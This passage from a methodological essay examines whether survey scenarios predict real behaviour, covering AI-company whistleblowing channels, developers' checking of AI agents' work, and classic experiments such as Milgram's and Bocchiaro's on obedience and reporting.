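| Logistics | 281 | 40 | 18% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues report in their summary that 31 percent of researchers would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. That is about 95 of the 306 people who got the question; the survey's other 218 respondents never saw it. The 31 percent also assumes that about 80 people who had not opposed the weapons, and were not asked about resigning, would not resign. This assumption is sensible, but excluding those 80 people raises the share to 42 percent. The 18 percent reported for logistics represents only seven people.

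The 31 percent figure is a poor forecast of resignations. It combines resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. Four in five respondents worked in academia, and few universities are likely to start building autonomous weapons, so many respondents would probably never face the choice they described. Staff at frontier companies, which develop the most capable models, have since resigned over safety, and more than 1,300 signed a letter in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But they had different jobs and different grievances, so we can't use their conduct to check the 31 percent figure.

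The differences between projects are more informative. The survey assigned projects to respondents at random and showed them all the same list of actions, so the drop from 31 percent to 11 percent and then 2 percent must largely reflect what people thought of the projects. Zhang and colleagues in effect ran a small scenario experiment that varied the kind of project but not the oversight, so their survey can't show whether people would act differently if their managers were watching.

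The prospect of being identified does not seem to have deterred respondents, which bears on oversight. Among the opponents of autonomous weapons, 34 percent said they would speak out publicly to the media or online, and the same share said they would do so anonymously. For surveillance, the figures were 36 percent publicly and 33 percent anonymously. Academics may have had little to fear, or it may be easier to say in a questionnaire that one would speak publicly than to do it. People inside AI companies seem to care much more about being identified. In a single year, AIWI counted sixteen cases in which insiders had raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

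### What insiders know about reporting channels

An internal channel for reporting concerns is part of the oversight condition, because a colleague who notices a false form needs someone to tell. AIWI has run two surveys of frontier-company staff on this subject. Its founder, Karl Koch, described interim results of the earlier one in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode:

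- 55 percent of respondents worked for a company that says it has a whistleblowing policy but did not know that the policy existed.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
- More than 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.

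AIWI recruited respondents by sending a separate link for each company through its own network, and later added a public call. This probably attracted people interested in whistleblowing, who should know more about reporting channels than their colleagues do. The share of all staff who are unaware of their company's policy may therefore be higher than 55 percent. The distrust of government is harder to interpret, because people who seek out a whistleblowing organisation may be unusually distrustful of official bodies.

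The later survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It follows much of the advice on protecting respondents. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and people on a work laptop can scan a code to switch to their own phone. AIWI says it won't rank the companies, so staff can't help their employer by flattering it. The survey screens out impostors with trivial questions that only an insider could answer. This avoids collecting names, though an insider could leak the answers or lie about everything else.

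The invitation promises "no metadata collection", but later says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous engineer might notice the contradiction. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the two passages using "metadata" in different senses. But people deciding whether to risk their jobs will read such promises closely, so the researcher should have someone check them for consistency. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

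The companies describe the same channels more favourably. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent them a questionnaire about their whistleblowing policies. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer this part. The other four gave these answers:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the people who handle reports investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
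| What may staff report? | Four of the five listed kinds of concern | All five | All five | Violations of laws and regulations |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but the policy names no technical protection |
| What does the policy specify about retaliation? | Penalties | Penalties and an investigation procedure | Penalties and an investigation procedure | None of the listed provisions |

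Companies have as much reason as engineers to give answers that look good. Google DeepMind, for example, said that its whistleblowing policy was public and pointed to Google's code of conduct and several internal policies. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for more openness, counted only OpenAI, out of six companies, as having published its policy. Google DeepMind and AIWI could both defend their answers, since they disagree about what counts as a published policy. All four companies also said that the people who handle reports could act independently, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Some of these answers may be out of date, because OpenAI (2026) has since revised its policy and The Information reported similar steps by Anthropic.

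Even if every answer in the table is accurate, it describes an oversight condition that many staff don't know they are working under. A scenario that mentions an anonymous hotline gives respondents information that more than half of the staff in AIWI's survey lacked about their own company's policy. Answers to such a scenario could overstate the effect of existing hotlines, because they could reflect what a hotline would do if everyone knew about it. The researcher could add a version in which the company has a policy that "you have never read", or ask respondents what they know about their own company's channels.

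Insiders also told AIWI things about punishment that a written policy would not contain. One felt uncomfortable even asking how the reporting procedure worked. Another expected that using it would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. In the engineer's scenario, the company penalizes last year's offender for signing falsely by taking them off release work. An engineer who refuses to sign may face the same quiet punishment, but the scenario does not cover that possibility.

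### The wider industry

Researchers who look beyond the frontier companies can reach more people, but they know less about who those people are. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, through Prolific and forums such as Reddit and Kaggle. Prolific let them select people by industry but not by job, so they relied on respondents to describe their own roles. Of the 450 people they recruited on Prolific, 120 did not finish the survey.

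Managers reported reducing risk through guidelines and training, developers by checking a model's outputs, and security staff mainly through encryption and access control. But familiarity with ethical principles varied more among people in the same kind of role than between roles. A researcher should therefore ask participants which principles they know, rather than assume that everyone with the title "engineer" knows the same ones.

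Baldwin and colleagues also found that familiarity with regulation, particularly the European Union's AI Act, was the best predictor of familiarity with ethical principles. Because respondents rated their own familiarity, this link could come from people who like to appear well informed claiming to know both, rather than from regulation teaching people ethics. A short quiz would help to separate knowledge from confidence. The researchers asked about knowledge and general practice, but not about whether people behave differently when someone checks.

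Interviewers at the University of Manchester came closer to that question when they spoke to AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that the engineers could readily name problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted to build but felt unable to. They blamed deadlines, box-ticking procedures and rewards for speed, and said that raising concerns could damage a career. The researchers call the result "compliance theatre", in which organisations signal ethical commitment without consistently acting on it.

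If this is right, what an audit can detect matters a great deal. An auditor who only confirms that every release has a signed form would find nothing wrong at a company where engineers sign whatever they are given.

The interviews are less convincing about who is to blame. Caroline Jay, who supervised the research, said it was "not a story about bad companies or bad engineers". But an engineer who has failed to raise a concern has an obvious motive to say the organisation made it impossible, and their managers might have told a different story about the same projects. The team plans a larger survey, which could show how common these experiences are, but it would have the same problem if only engineers answered. A critical-incident interview would help more, because the interviewer could ask exactly what happened the last time the engineer proposed a safeguard, and who turned it down.

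### Developers who supervise AI agents

Programmers increasingly hand work to AI agents and then have to decide how closely to check it, which makes them operators as well as developers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about this in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. They deliberately did not define oversight. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four kinds of checking:

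- setting limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete
- planning the task together with the agent
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result afterwards.

These developers rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They preferred to give it small tasks and check the results. Because "human oversight" suggests watching the agent, a scenario writer might have built the whole study around something these developers rarely did.

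How thoroughly the developers checked an agent's work depended on the task. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Many also took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had done what its plan described or treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. All of these developers could truthfully answer "yes" to a general question about whether they review an agent's work.

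Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers had not planned this, but developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition between companies. The findings therefore apply mainly to one employer. Developers may also have been careful about what they told a colleague, although several admitted to checking very little.

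Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, about a year later, and used the findings to write a survey for another 115. People said they decided whether to let an agent act based on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Time pressure affected how closely they checked. Some watched the agent as it worked, which Dhanorkar and colleagues had found to be rare. Tools or habits may have changed between the studies, or the two teams may have spoken to different kinds of people.

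Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. Interviews can miss this, because people who approve requests out of habit may not notice, and would then describe in good faith a more careful routine than the one they follow. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found such a gap between what code reviewers said they intended and what they did. To find out how carefully an operator reads the fiftieth request of the day, a researcher needs a record of the approvals or a planted-fault test.

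### Direct questions compared with scenarios

These studies contain many details that a scenario writer would be unlikely to invent. Koch said in The Cognitive Revolution that at least one frontier company's misuse monitoring was broken for three or four weeks after a major release. He also described there a Google employee who gained legal protection partly because the word "fraud" happened to appear in some emails. One developer who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues could not choose the model behind the agent, because another team had set it up. Knowing of such cases would change how a writer designs a study. A scenario for operators, for example, might vary whether the agent's code has passed its tests, because that seems to determine whether some people read it at all.

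Direct questions are much worse at showing what oversight does. Companies don't assign auditors at random, so staff who work under an auditor differ from other staff in many other ways. Suppose a company sends its auditors mainly to rushed releases, because those worry it most. The numbers are invented, and the engineers all answer truthfully about whether they signed a false form:

| | Releases with a tight deadline | False forms under a tight deadline | False forms with enough time | False forms overall |
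|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an auditor | 80% | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Without an auditor | 20% | 40% | 10% | 16% |

Auditors reduce false forms by 10 percentage points under a tight deadline and by 5 points when there is enough time. But in the overall figures, they appear to increase false forms by 9 points, because most audited releases were rushed. A researcher who thought to ask about deadlines could correct for this. Any other difference between audited and unaudited releases could distort the figures in the same way, including differences nobody thought to ask about.

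A randomised scenario removes this problem because the computer decides who reads about an auditor, but the answers concern an invented release at an invented company. If real engineers would have asked a committee for an exception and the scenario doesn't allow it, the result, however precise, describes behaviour in a situation that doesn't arise in practice.

Engineers can report in an interview that they felt rushed or that a manager was angry. They are less able to know what they would have done if one fact had been different, so their answers about how much an auditor would influence them are less reliable. An engineer who says "I would have refused anyway" may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. The "what if" question at the end of a critical-incident interview has the same weakness. It can help explain why an auditor might matter, but a dozen answers can't establish how much one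 does.

For most studies, it makes sense to interview staff first and base the scenario on what they say. If several engineers say that refusing to sign would make them miss their next promotion, for example, the scenario can mention a promotion. The scenario can then go into an anonymous survey, followed by questions about past conduct, which could influence answers to the scenario if they came first.

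Asking both kinds of question in one survey also allows a rough check. Some respondents will already work under an arrangement like the one in the scenario, in which a colleague compares one form in twenty with the logs. If 5 percent of them say they would sign the imaginary form, but 25 percent report having signed a real one in similar circumstances, the answers to the scenario probably make people look better than they are. Salerno and colleagues' questionnaire for 115 practitioners, which they wrote after the interviews, could have included this check.

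## Predicted and actual conduct in laboratory experiments

Engineers' answers to a scenario and their memories of past conduct are both self-reports. In a laboratory, researchers can describe a situation to some people, put others into it, and compare the first group's predictions with the second group's behavior. Psychologists have run several such experiments, and in most of them people gave in to authority or kept quiet far more often than predicted. The size of the gap varies a lot, though, and sometimes people did so less often than predicted.

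### A request to mislead fellow students

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) describes the experiment closest to the engineer's form. A person in authority asked participants to make a misleading statement about something dangerous, and they could alert a committee.

The participants were 149 students at VU University Amsterdam, who received €7 or course credit. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each of them to name a few fellow students. He then described a study in Rome in which six people had spent time completely isolated, unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on because stopping would have spoiled the data. He said he now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive to isolation.

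The experimenter needed a message persuading the named students to take part. It had to be enthusiastic, include at least two words from a list ("exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb") and leave out the ill effects. He left the student alone for three minutes to think, then led the student to a second room with a computer and left again for seven minutes. That room also had a mailbox and forms from a university committee that was still deciding whether to approve the study. Any student who thought the study unethical could submit a form anonymously.

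Bocchiaro and colleagues also described the setting in detail to 138 other students at the university and asked them what they would do and what the average student there would do.

| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What the 149 students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

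The 76.5 percent figure slightly understates how many students did as they were told. Nine of the 14 who reported the study had also written the message, so 123 of the 149 students (83 percent) wrote it in all. Refusing should have been fairly easy, because students could leave at any time without penalty, nobody watched them as they typed, and the people they were misleading were their friends and classmates.

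The gap in reporting is harder to interpret. Most of the students who refused did so in the first room, and the experimenter noticed that they then took little interest in their surroundings. Some may never have looked at the forms. The 138 students who read about the setting could hardly overlook the committee, since they were considering the whole situation at once. Part of the difference between 64.5 and 9.4 percent may therefore arise because the readers were told about the reporting channel, while students in the experiment had to notice it. The AI staff who did not know that their company had a whistleblowing policy were in a similar position to the students who may have missed the forms.

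### Forecasts of obedience

The best-known comparison of predicted and actual conduct comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale. An experimenter told participants to give a man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time, from 15 volts up to 450. The man was an accomplice and received no shocks. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, asked 14 psychology students to predict how 100 Americans would behave. On average they expected 1.2 percent to continue to the end, and the most pessimistic student said 3 percent. In the experiment, 26 of 40 participants (65 percent) continued to the end.

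Psychiatrists' predictions were no more accurate. Milgram recalled in *The Perils of Obedience* that they expected about one person in a thousand to give the highest shock and only 4 percent to reach 300 volts. All 40 participants in the 1963 experiment reached 300 volts.

Milgram's forecasters predicted only other people's conduct, but in 2025 Philip Mazzocco and colleagues asked people to predict their own as well. In their study, 414 adults read a first-person account of the experiment and chose the point at which they, and the average person, would stop. According to Neuroscience News' *Most People Overestimate Their Moral Courage Under Pressure*, respondents predicted on average that they would stop at about the seventh of the 30 switches (105 volts) and that the average person would stop at about the twelfth (180 volts).

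The researchers told half the respondents that 65 percent of the original participants had continued to the strongest shock. This raised their forecasts for the average person but did not significantly raise the shock level they predicted for themselves. Any one of them could have been right about themselves, since 35 percent of the original participants did stop early. But a group of ordinary people cannot all be more defiant than the average person, so many of them must have been wrong about themselves or about everyone else.

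The text that respondents read, published as *Basic Instructions for Participants*, may have widened the gap. It describes the experimenter's four replies to someone who wants to stop and explains that a fourth refusal ends the session. Milgram's participants did not know this. Respondents then had to say at what voltage, "if any", they would "disobey and end the study", wording that presents disobedience as the normal outcome.

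Mazzocco and colleagues did not run Milgram's experiment themselves, so they compared present-day forecasts with conduct from the 1960s. The time gap matters less than it seems, because *Doubting the power of prestige*, a recent replication, found levels of obedience close to Milgram's, and Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, found no trend in obedience across studies published between 1963 and 1985.

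Knowing about Milgram's experiments does not seem to help people resist the pressure to obey. Blass describes an unpublished 1982 study in which Shelton gave 24 people a detailed summary of Milgram's work, questioned them about it and then had them supervise another person giving the shocks in a similar session. That person, an actor, became distressed and begged to stop, but 22 of the 24 supervisors insisted on continuing to 450 volts. Telling engineers how many of their colleagues sign false forms may therefore not make their answers to a scenario more realistic.

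### Harassment and racism

In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (2001), Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a male interviewer asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The researchers told them to write how they would react and "not how you think you should react".

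The researchers then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women who believed they were applying for it. Half the applicants heard the same three questions among ordinary ones. The other half heard questions that were equally surprising but not sexual, such as whether people found them morbid.

| | 197 women who imagined the questions | 25 applicants who heard them |
|---|---|---|
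| Refused to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Asked why the interviewer wanted to know, but answered | 15% | 36% |
| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |

Twenty-five applicants is a small group, but if 14 percent or more of all such applicants would refuse, it is very unlikely that none of the 25 would have done so. Most of the applicants who asked the interviewer why he wanted to know waited until the end, when he invited questions. Telling participants to describe what they would do, and to ignore what they should do, did not make their imagined answers accurate.

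The figures for emotions are less comparable. The women who imagined the interview described their feelings, while the applicants rated a list of emotions, and any level of fear counted. Someone who would not write "afraid" unprompted might still tick "a little". But the harassment did frighten people, since the applicants who heard the sexual questions reported more fear than those who heard the merely odd ones.

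Kerry Kawakami and colleagues compared people's predicted and actual reactions to racism in an experiment described in Yong's (2009) *People overestimate their reactions to racism*. They seated each non-black volunteer with two actors, one white and one black. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee while leaving the room, and the white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark or used a racial slur. Later the volunteer had to pick one of the two as a partner for a word task. Between 10 and 20 percent of people who only read about the incident said they would pick the white actor, but 63 percent of those who witnessed it did. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists* gives slightly different figures with the same pattern.

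Kawakami and colleagues varied the white actor's comment for both readers and witnesses, so their experiment tests whether people correctly predict the comment's effect. Readers wrongly expected the racist comments to upset them badly; witnesses who heard one were no more distressed than those who heard no comment. If anything, witnesses were more likely to choose the white actor after a racist comment than after silence.

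Kawakami's readers, who read about a racist remark and then chose between the speaker and the target, could see what the question was about, which made it easier to look good if they wanted to. The witnesses thought they were choosing a partner for a word task. Two other psychologists, Smith and Mackie, suggested in the Yale Daily News that the readers had thought of themselves as egalitarians, while the witnesses had acted as cooperative research participants who attended only to their task. An engineer may likewise answer a survey as a citizen worried about AI but sign the form as a helpful member of a team.

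### Smaller gaps and a reversal

A forecast of 1.2 percent against an obedience rate of 65 percent is an extreme pairing. Blass collected later studies in which people who did not know Milgram's results predicted much more obedience:

| Forecasters | Predicted share giving the highest shock |
|---|---|
| Milgram's psychology students | 1.2% |
| Bierbrauer's participants (1974), who watched or acted out a session | about 12% |
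| Mixon's participants (1971), who heard Milgram's own account of his method | 34% (women) and 44% (men) |

Two other studies measured the share of forecasters who expected complete obedience. Twenty-seven percent of the people who read Kaufmann and Kooman's description (1967) predicted that the person giving the shocks would continue to the end. In a 1994 study, 24 percent of Canadian officer candidates who saw a short video predicted that other Canadians would obey fully.

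The actual obedience rate also varied across the standard versions of the experiment that Blass reviewed, from 28 percent in an Australian study to 91 percent in an American one. Mixon's participants predicted a higher rate than the Australian study found.

Mixon also changed the description, and none of his participants predicted complete obedience when it made clear that the man receiving the shocks was in danger, while 90 percent did when it played down the danger. Mixon argued that forecasters and participants in the experiment often respond to different situations. Milgram's participants heard a calm scientist assure them that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, and many may have assumed that a university would not let anyone come to harm. Bierbrauer, by contrast, told his forecasters that the shocks were "potentially dangerous". On this view, forecasters can understand people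 well enough and still mispredict the obedience rate because the description misled them about the situation.

This reading doesn't make the participants' conduct harmless. Blass quotes the sociologist V. Lee Hamilton, who compares them to employees who produce unsafe products because they believe their company would never endanger its customers. The comparison also fits an engineer who signs for two missing tests and trusts that someone else would have stopped a dangerous release.

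People can also behave better than predicted. When Teper and colleagues (2011) gave people an opportunity to cheat, they cheated less than forecast. Researchers therefore can't assume that respondents always overstate how well they would behave, and a standard correction (say, doubling the share who admit they would sign) could make an estimate worse.

### What people think drives whistleblowing

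People may also misjudge which circumstances influence them, and a study of oversight depends on exactly this. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, used a 2010 survey that 42,020 US federal employees had answered. It asked how likely they were to report various wrongdoers. It also asked employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year whether they had reported it. For the employees who had seen such activity, the researchers could check which attitudes went with each kind of answer:

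| Attitude or belief | Link with what employees said they would do | Link with what they said they had done |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the public and other people's rights | More reporting | More reporting |
| Loyalty to colleagues and the organisation | Less reporting | Less reporting |
| Fear of reprisal | Less reporting | No clear link |
| Wanting protection, such as anonymity | No clear link | Less reporting |
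| Doubts about how serious or provable the wrongdoing was | No clear link | Less reporting |
| Belief that the organisation is fair | No clear link | More reporting |

Fear of reprisal may affect actual reporting as well as hypothetical answers. Employees who attached more importance to protection from reprisal were less likely to have reported anything, and that attitude is hard to separate from fear. The result for doubts seems more useful, because a hypothetical question usually tells respondents that the wrongdoing has happened, whereas real witnesses have to decide whether they have seen enough. A scenario about a colleague who notices a false form could usefully vary how sure the colleague is.

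The survey measured attitudes after the event, and an employee who reported a fraud and suffered for it may have become more fearful since.

In a second study, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 American workers how likely they would be to report unethical behaviour, and then how important each of 14 factors would be in predicting whether someone at their organisation would report it. Concern for others and loyalty were the only significant predictors of how likely workers said they would be to report. But the workers ranked these two factors ninth and eleventh in importance, and ranked protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and the organisation's fairness highest.

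This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers tested the rankings against workers' stated willingness and had no record of what the workers did. In Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, Dungan suggests that companies rely too much on structural changes and neglect moral concerns. The data can't settle that, because they compare employees with different attitudes, while a company that introduces a protected hotline changes the situation for everyone. But they are one more reason to vary the auditor at random instead of asking engineers how much an auditor would influence them.

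### Four explanations of the gap

A common explanation is that people reading a scenario do not feel what they would feel in the real situation. Woodzicka and LaFrance's interviews support this explanation. The more afraid an applicant was, the less likely she was to challenge the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40), while anger made no difference. Because there were only 25 applicants, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.7, but the finding suggests why women who imagined being angry also imagined confronting the interviewer.

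In Kawakami's experiment, however, the readers expected more emotion than the witnesses felt. Misjudging emotion can therefore cause errors in either direction. An engineer who reads the scenario at home may underestimate the dread of disappointing a manager, and so overestimate how likely they are to refuse. They may also underestimate the dread of being caught, and so underestimate how much an auditor would affect their behavior.

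Self-flattery explains only a small part of the gap between predicted and actual obedience. In Bocchiaro's experiment, students predicted 3.6 percent obedience for themselves and 18.8 percent for the average student. If we treat that difference as self-flattery, it accounts for about 15 of the 73 points between the students' predictions for themselves and the actual rate. The other 58 points come from misjudging people in general. Milgram's forecasters were predicting other people's conduct, and their predictions were among the least accurate.

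In both Bocchiaro's and Mazzocco's studies, people predicted others' behavior more accurately than their own, but they were still far off. This is relevant to asking engineers how many of 100 colleagues would sign. Bocchiaro's students gave an estimate of 4 percent for themselves and 19 percent for others, but the actual figure was 77 percent.

The evidence better fits the explanation that people underestimate social pressure. When Milgram let participants choose any voltage, the average was below 60 volts, and 38 of 40 people went no higher than 150. So the experimenter's instructions produced most of the severe shocks. The Open University reports that members of the public expected people to stop at around 140 volts, but the average under instructions was 368. Their forecast was much closer to what participants did when they chose the voltage themselves.

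Milgram thought that participants continued partly because stopping would have seemed rude or arrogant. That motive sounds weak in a written description, which may be why forecasters give it little weight. Describing the pressure does not seem to be enough to make forecasts accurate, since Mazzocco's text included all four of the experimenter's replies. Kawakami's forecasters did no better after watching a video filmed from the witness's point of view, and some of Bierbrauer's were still wrong after playing the role of the person giving the shocks.

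A full simulation may predict conduct better. *Shock treatment* restaged Milgram's experiments using "immersive digital realism", and participants behaved much as Milgram's had. They also gave stronger shocks in the versions where Milgram's averages were higher, so the simulation reproduced the differences between versions as well as the overall level of obedience.

Almost everyone in that study refused to continue after the experimenter told them they had no other choice, which was the reply most like an order. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the victim tended to go further. These results suggest that participants continued less from fear of authority than from a wish to help with something worthwhile. In the engineer's scenario, the manager "asks you to sign today", but respondents have no reason to like the manager or care about the release. A writer could add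 a version in which the team has worked on the model for a year and is counting on the engineer.

Bocchiaro and colleagues favour a further explanation, that people may be able to predict their conduct in familiar situations but find complex and unfamiliar ones too hard to grasp by imagination alone. This is plausible for a laboratory with a sinister experimenter and a mailbox, but less so for a job interview, which many young women have experienced and where the gap between predicted and actual conduct was just as wide. Mixon's results also fit it poorly, because his participants had no experience of giving electric shocks and came fairly close.

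None of these experiments gave the same people a familiar and an unfamiliar version of one choice, so none properly tests whether unfamiliarity makes predictions less accurate. An engineer who signs release forms every month knows the form and the manager but may never have met an embedded evaluator. If unfamiliarity does reduce accuracy, the engineer's answers about a form that nobody checks should be more trustworthy than those about the new kind of oversight, which regulators most want to know about.

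### How far Bocchiaro's verdict reaches

Bocchiaro and colleagues conclude that scenario studies of this kind generate "spurious conclusions of limited generalizability". Their evidence for this is very strong when it comes to the level of obedience in their own setting. The researchers did not randomly assign people to predict or to act, but both groups came from the same university, and chance could account for only 7 or 8 points of the 73-point gap between predicted and actual obedience. A difference in who volunteered would have to be enormous to explain the rest of the gap.

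Because the students who made predictions were not the ones who took part in the experiment, we can't tell which individuals would have predicted their own behavior wrongly. If the two groups were alike, at least 73 percent of students would have predicted defiance and then obeyed. We also can't tell whether the few who reported the study would have predicted doing so, which matters to anyone who hopes to use scenario answers to identify trustworthy staff. Asking the same students beforehand would have settled this, but it would also have given away the experiment.

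Both groups were students, and those in the experiment were about 21 on average. They had no professional code, no experience of the committee, and nothing at stake beyond €7 or course credit and an awkward conversation. An engineer has more to lose, whether by refusing or by signing, and knows the rules better. These differences could make the gap between predicted and actual conduct larger or smaller, and matched studies of professionals are better evidence of the direction.

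The experiment also covers only one setting, and the share of people who report wrongdoing depends heavily on the setting. In *Business Ethics in Organizations* (2016), Bartuli, Mir Djawadi and Fahr paired students as managers and employees in an imaginary company. In 88 of 111 pairs, the manager kept money meant for a real charity, and 33 of those 88 employees (38 percent) reported it, even though reporting cost them money. The employees had several rounds to act and knew nobody else could expose the manager. In the federal survey, nearly half of the employees who had seen wrongdoing said they had told someone with the authority to act. Compared with these figures, a prediction of 64.5 percent looks optimistic but not absurd.

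The largest limitation for research on oversight is that Bocchiaro and colleagues did not vary the oversight. Every student had the same committee, mailbox and seven minutes alone. The results show that predicted levels can be far off, but not whether students would have correctly predicted the effect of a change in oversight, such as a committee member reading each message before it went out.

The other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people can predict the effect of a change in the situation. Kawakami's readers expected a racist comment to change how they felt, but it did not change how people felt when they heard it. Mixon's forecasters changed their predictions substantially when the description changed. Real obedience also varied, from 0 to 92.5 percent across Milgram's versions, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*. Mixon's descriptions do not match those versions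 one for one, so the results cannot show how well the forecasts tracked the real changes. A researcher could test this by repeating Bocchiaro's experiment with and without a committee member who reads the messages, and asking a separate group to predict the result of each version.

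## Professionals and firms tested both ways

Researchers have compared what some company agents, doctors and employers say they would do with what they actually do. These people face the choice every week, whereas students in a laboratory usually face it only once and have little to lose. Such comparisons can test whether the answers correctly predict how often people act a certain way, how their behavior changes with circumstances, or both, though many studies can test only one.

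### Company-formation agents

The largest test of rule-following by firms concerns shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who owns an asset. Governments ban anonymous shell companies to fight money laundering, corruption and terrorist financing. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) describes a worldwide experiment on whether the ban works. *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation* (Findley, Laney and colleagues, 2017) compares such an experiment with a survey. The researchers first asked nearly 4,000 firms in more than 180 countries to set up an anonymous company, without revealing that the request was part of a study. They then invited the same firms to take part openly in a survey experiment that varied the request in similar ways.

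The two experiments led to different conclusions. Findley and colleagues link the difference to social desirability and to which firms chose to answer. Petzold and Wolbring reviewed earlier validation studies and place this study among those where vignettes failed to reproduce real conduct at all.

Firms that don't answer a survey can distort its results even if nobody lies, just as safety staff who ignore one can. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms would sell an anonymous company. If 5 percent of those 100 answer the survey and 20 percent of the other 900 do, the researcher gets answers from 5 sellers and 180 others. About 3 percent of the answers will then come from firms that would sell, although the true share is 10 percent. A researcher who has already tested the same firms can check for this by looking up how the 185 that answered responded to the earlier request. If about 3 percent of them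 had agreed to sell, the missing firms explain the gap. If 10 percent had, some of the survey answers were false.

When a firm is tested both ways, a different person may also respond each time. An assistant might reply to customers while a compliance officer fills in questionnaires, and the officer may not know what the assistant does. The same could be true of the AI companies that described their whistleblowing policies to the Future of Life Institute.

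### Doctors and undercover patients

Medicine has the cleanest evidence on levels. Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, sent trained undercover patients to clinics and hospitals in three provinces in 2015 and completed 274 visits. Each patient complained of a fever and a persistent cough, and mentioned night sweats and weight loss if the doctor asked the right questions. These are classic signs of tuberculosis, so each visit was in effect a planted-fault test with the illness as the fault. The researchers counted a visit as correct if the doctor ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test or referred the patient to a better-equipped clinic, even if the doctor also prescribed useless drugs.

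A few weeks later, fieldworkers returned to 243 of the doctors, all from village clinics and township health centres, and acted out the same case as a vignette. The doctors managed 81 percent of the vignette cases correctly, 45 percentage points more than with the undercover patients, and their antibiotic prescribing rate was 24 points lower. Only nine doctors said they had suspected a visitor of being an undercover patient, and six of their descriptions matched the actual one.

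*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) reports an even larger gap in Delhi, where clinicians ordered an X-ray or sputum test 62 percentage points more often in vignettes than in practice. On that measure, which leaves out referrals, the Chinese gap was 47 points. Adjusting the Delhi answers by the Chinese figure would still have left an error of 15 points.

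Vignettes like these measure knowledge as well as intention. The fieldworkers asked the Chinese doctors to proceed as they would with a real patient, but a doctor who did not recognise tuberculosis could not give the right answer, whatever they intended. The results suggest that about 19 percent of the doctors did not know what to do, 36 percent knew and did it, and 45 percent knew but did something else. This breakdown assumes that everyone who acted correctly in practice also answered the vignette correctly.

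The doctors in the last group had reasons that the vignette left out. Sylvia and colleagues point out that clinics earned money from selling drugs, so doctors had a motive to keep patients rather than refer them. Many patients with a cough do not have tuberculosis, so a doctor might also prefer to wait. Overwork is a less convincing explanation, because when the undercover patient arrived, on average only about one patient was waiting at a township health centre and fewer were waiting at a village clinic.

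The 45-point gap does not carry over directly to the engineer, who already knows that two tests are missing. The medical case is closer to that of an operator who has to notice that an AI agent's request would delete customer records. A scenario that points out the danger and asks whether the operator would approve the request leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is noticing the danger.

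The comparisons in China and Delhi used a single version of the patient, so they do not show whether vignettes correctly measure the effect of changing a detail in the case. In Mumbai and Patna, researchers sent out more than one version, including patients who carried an abnormal X-ray or a positive laboratory result. Daniels and colleagues found that clinicians responded strongly to such changes. If researchers gave the same clinicians the same versions as vignettes, they could compare the effect of a positive test result on paper and in practice.

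### When the average is right by accident

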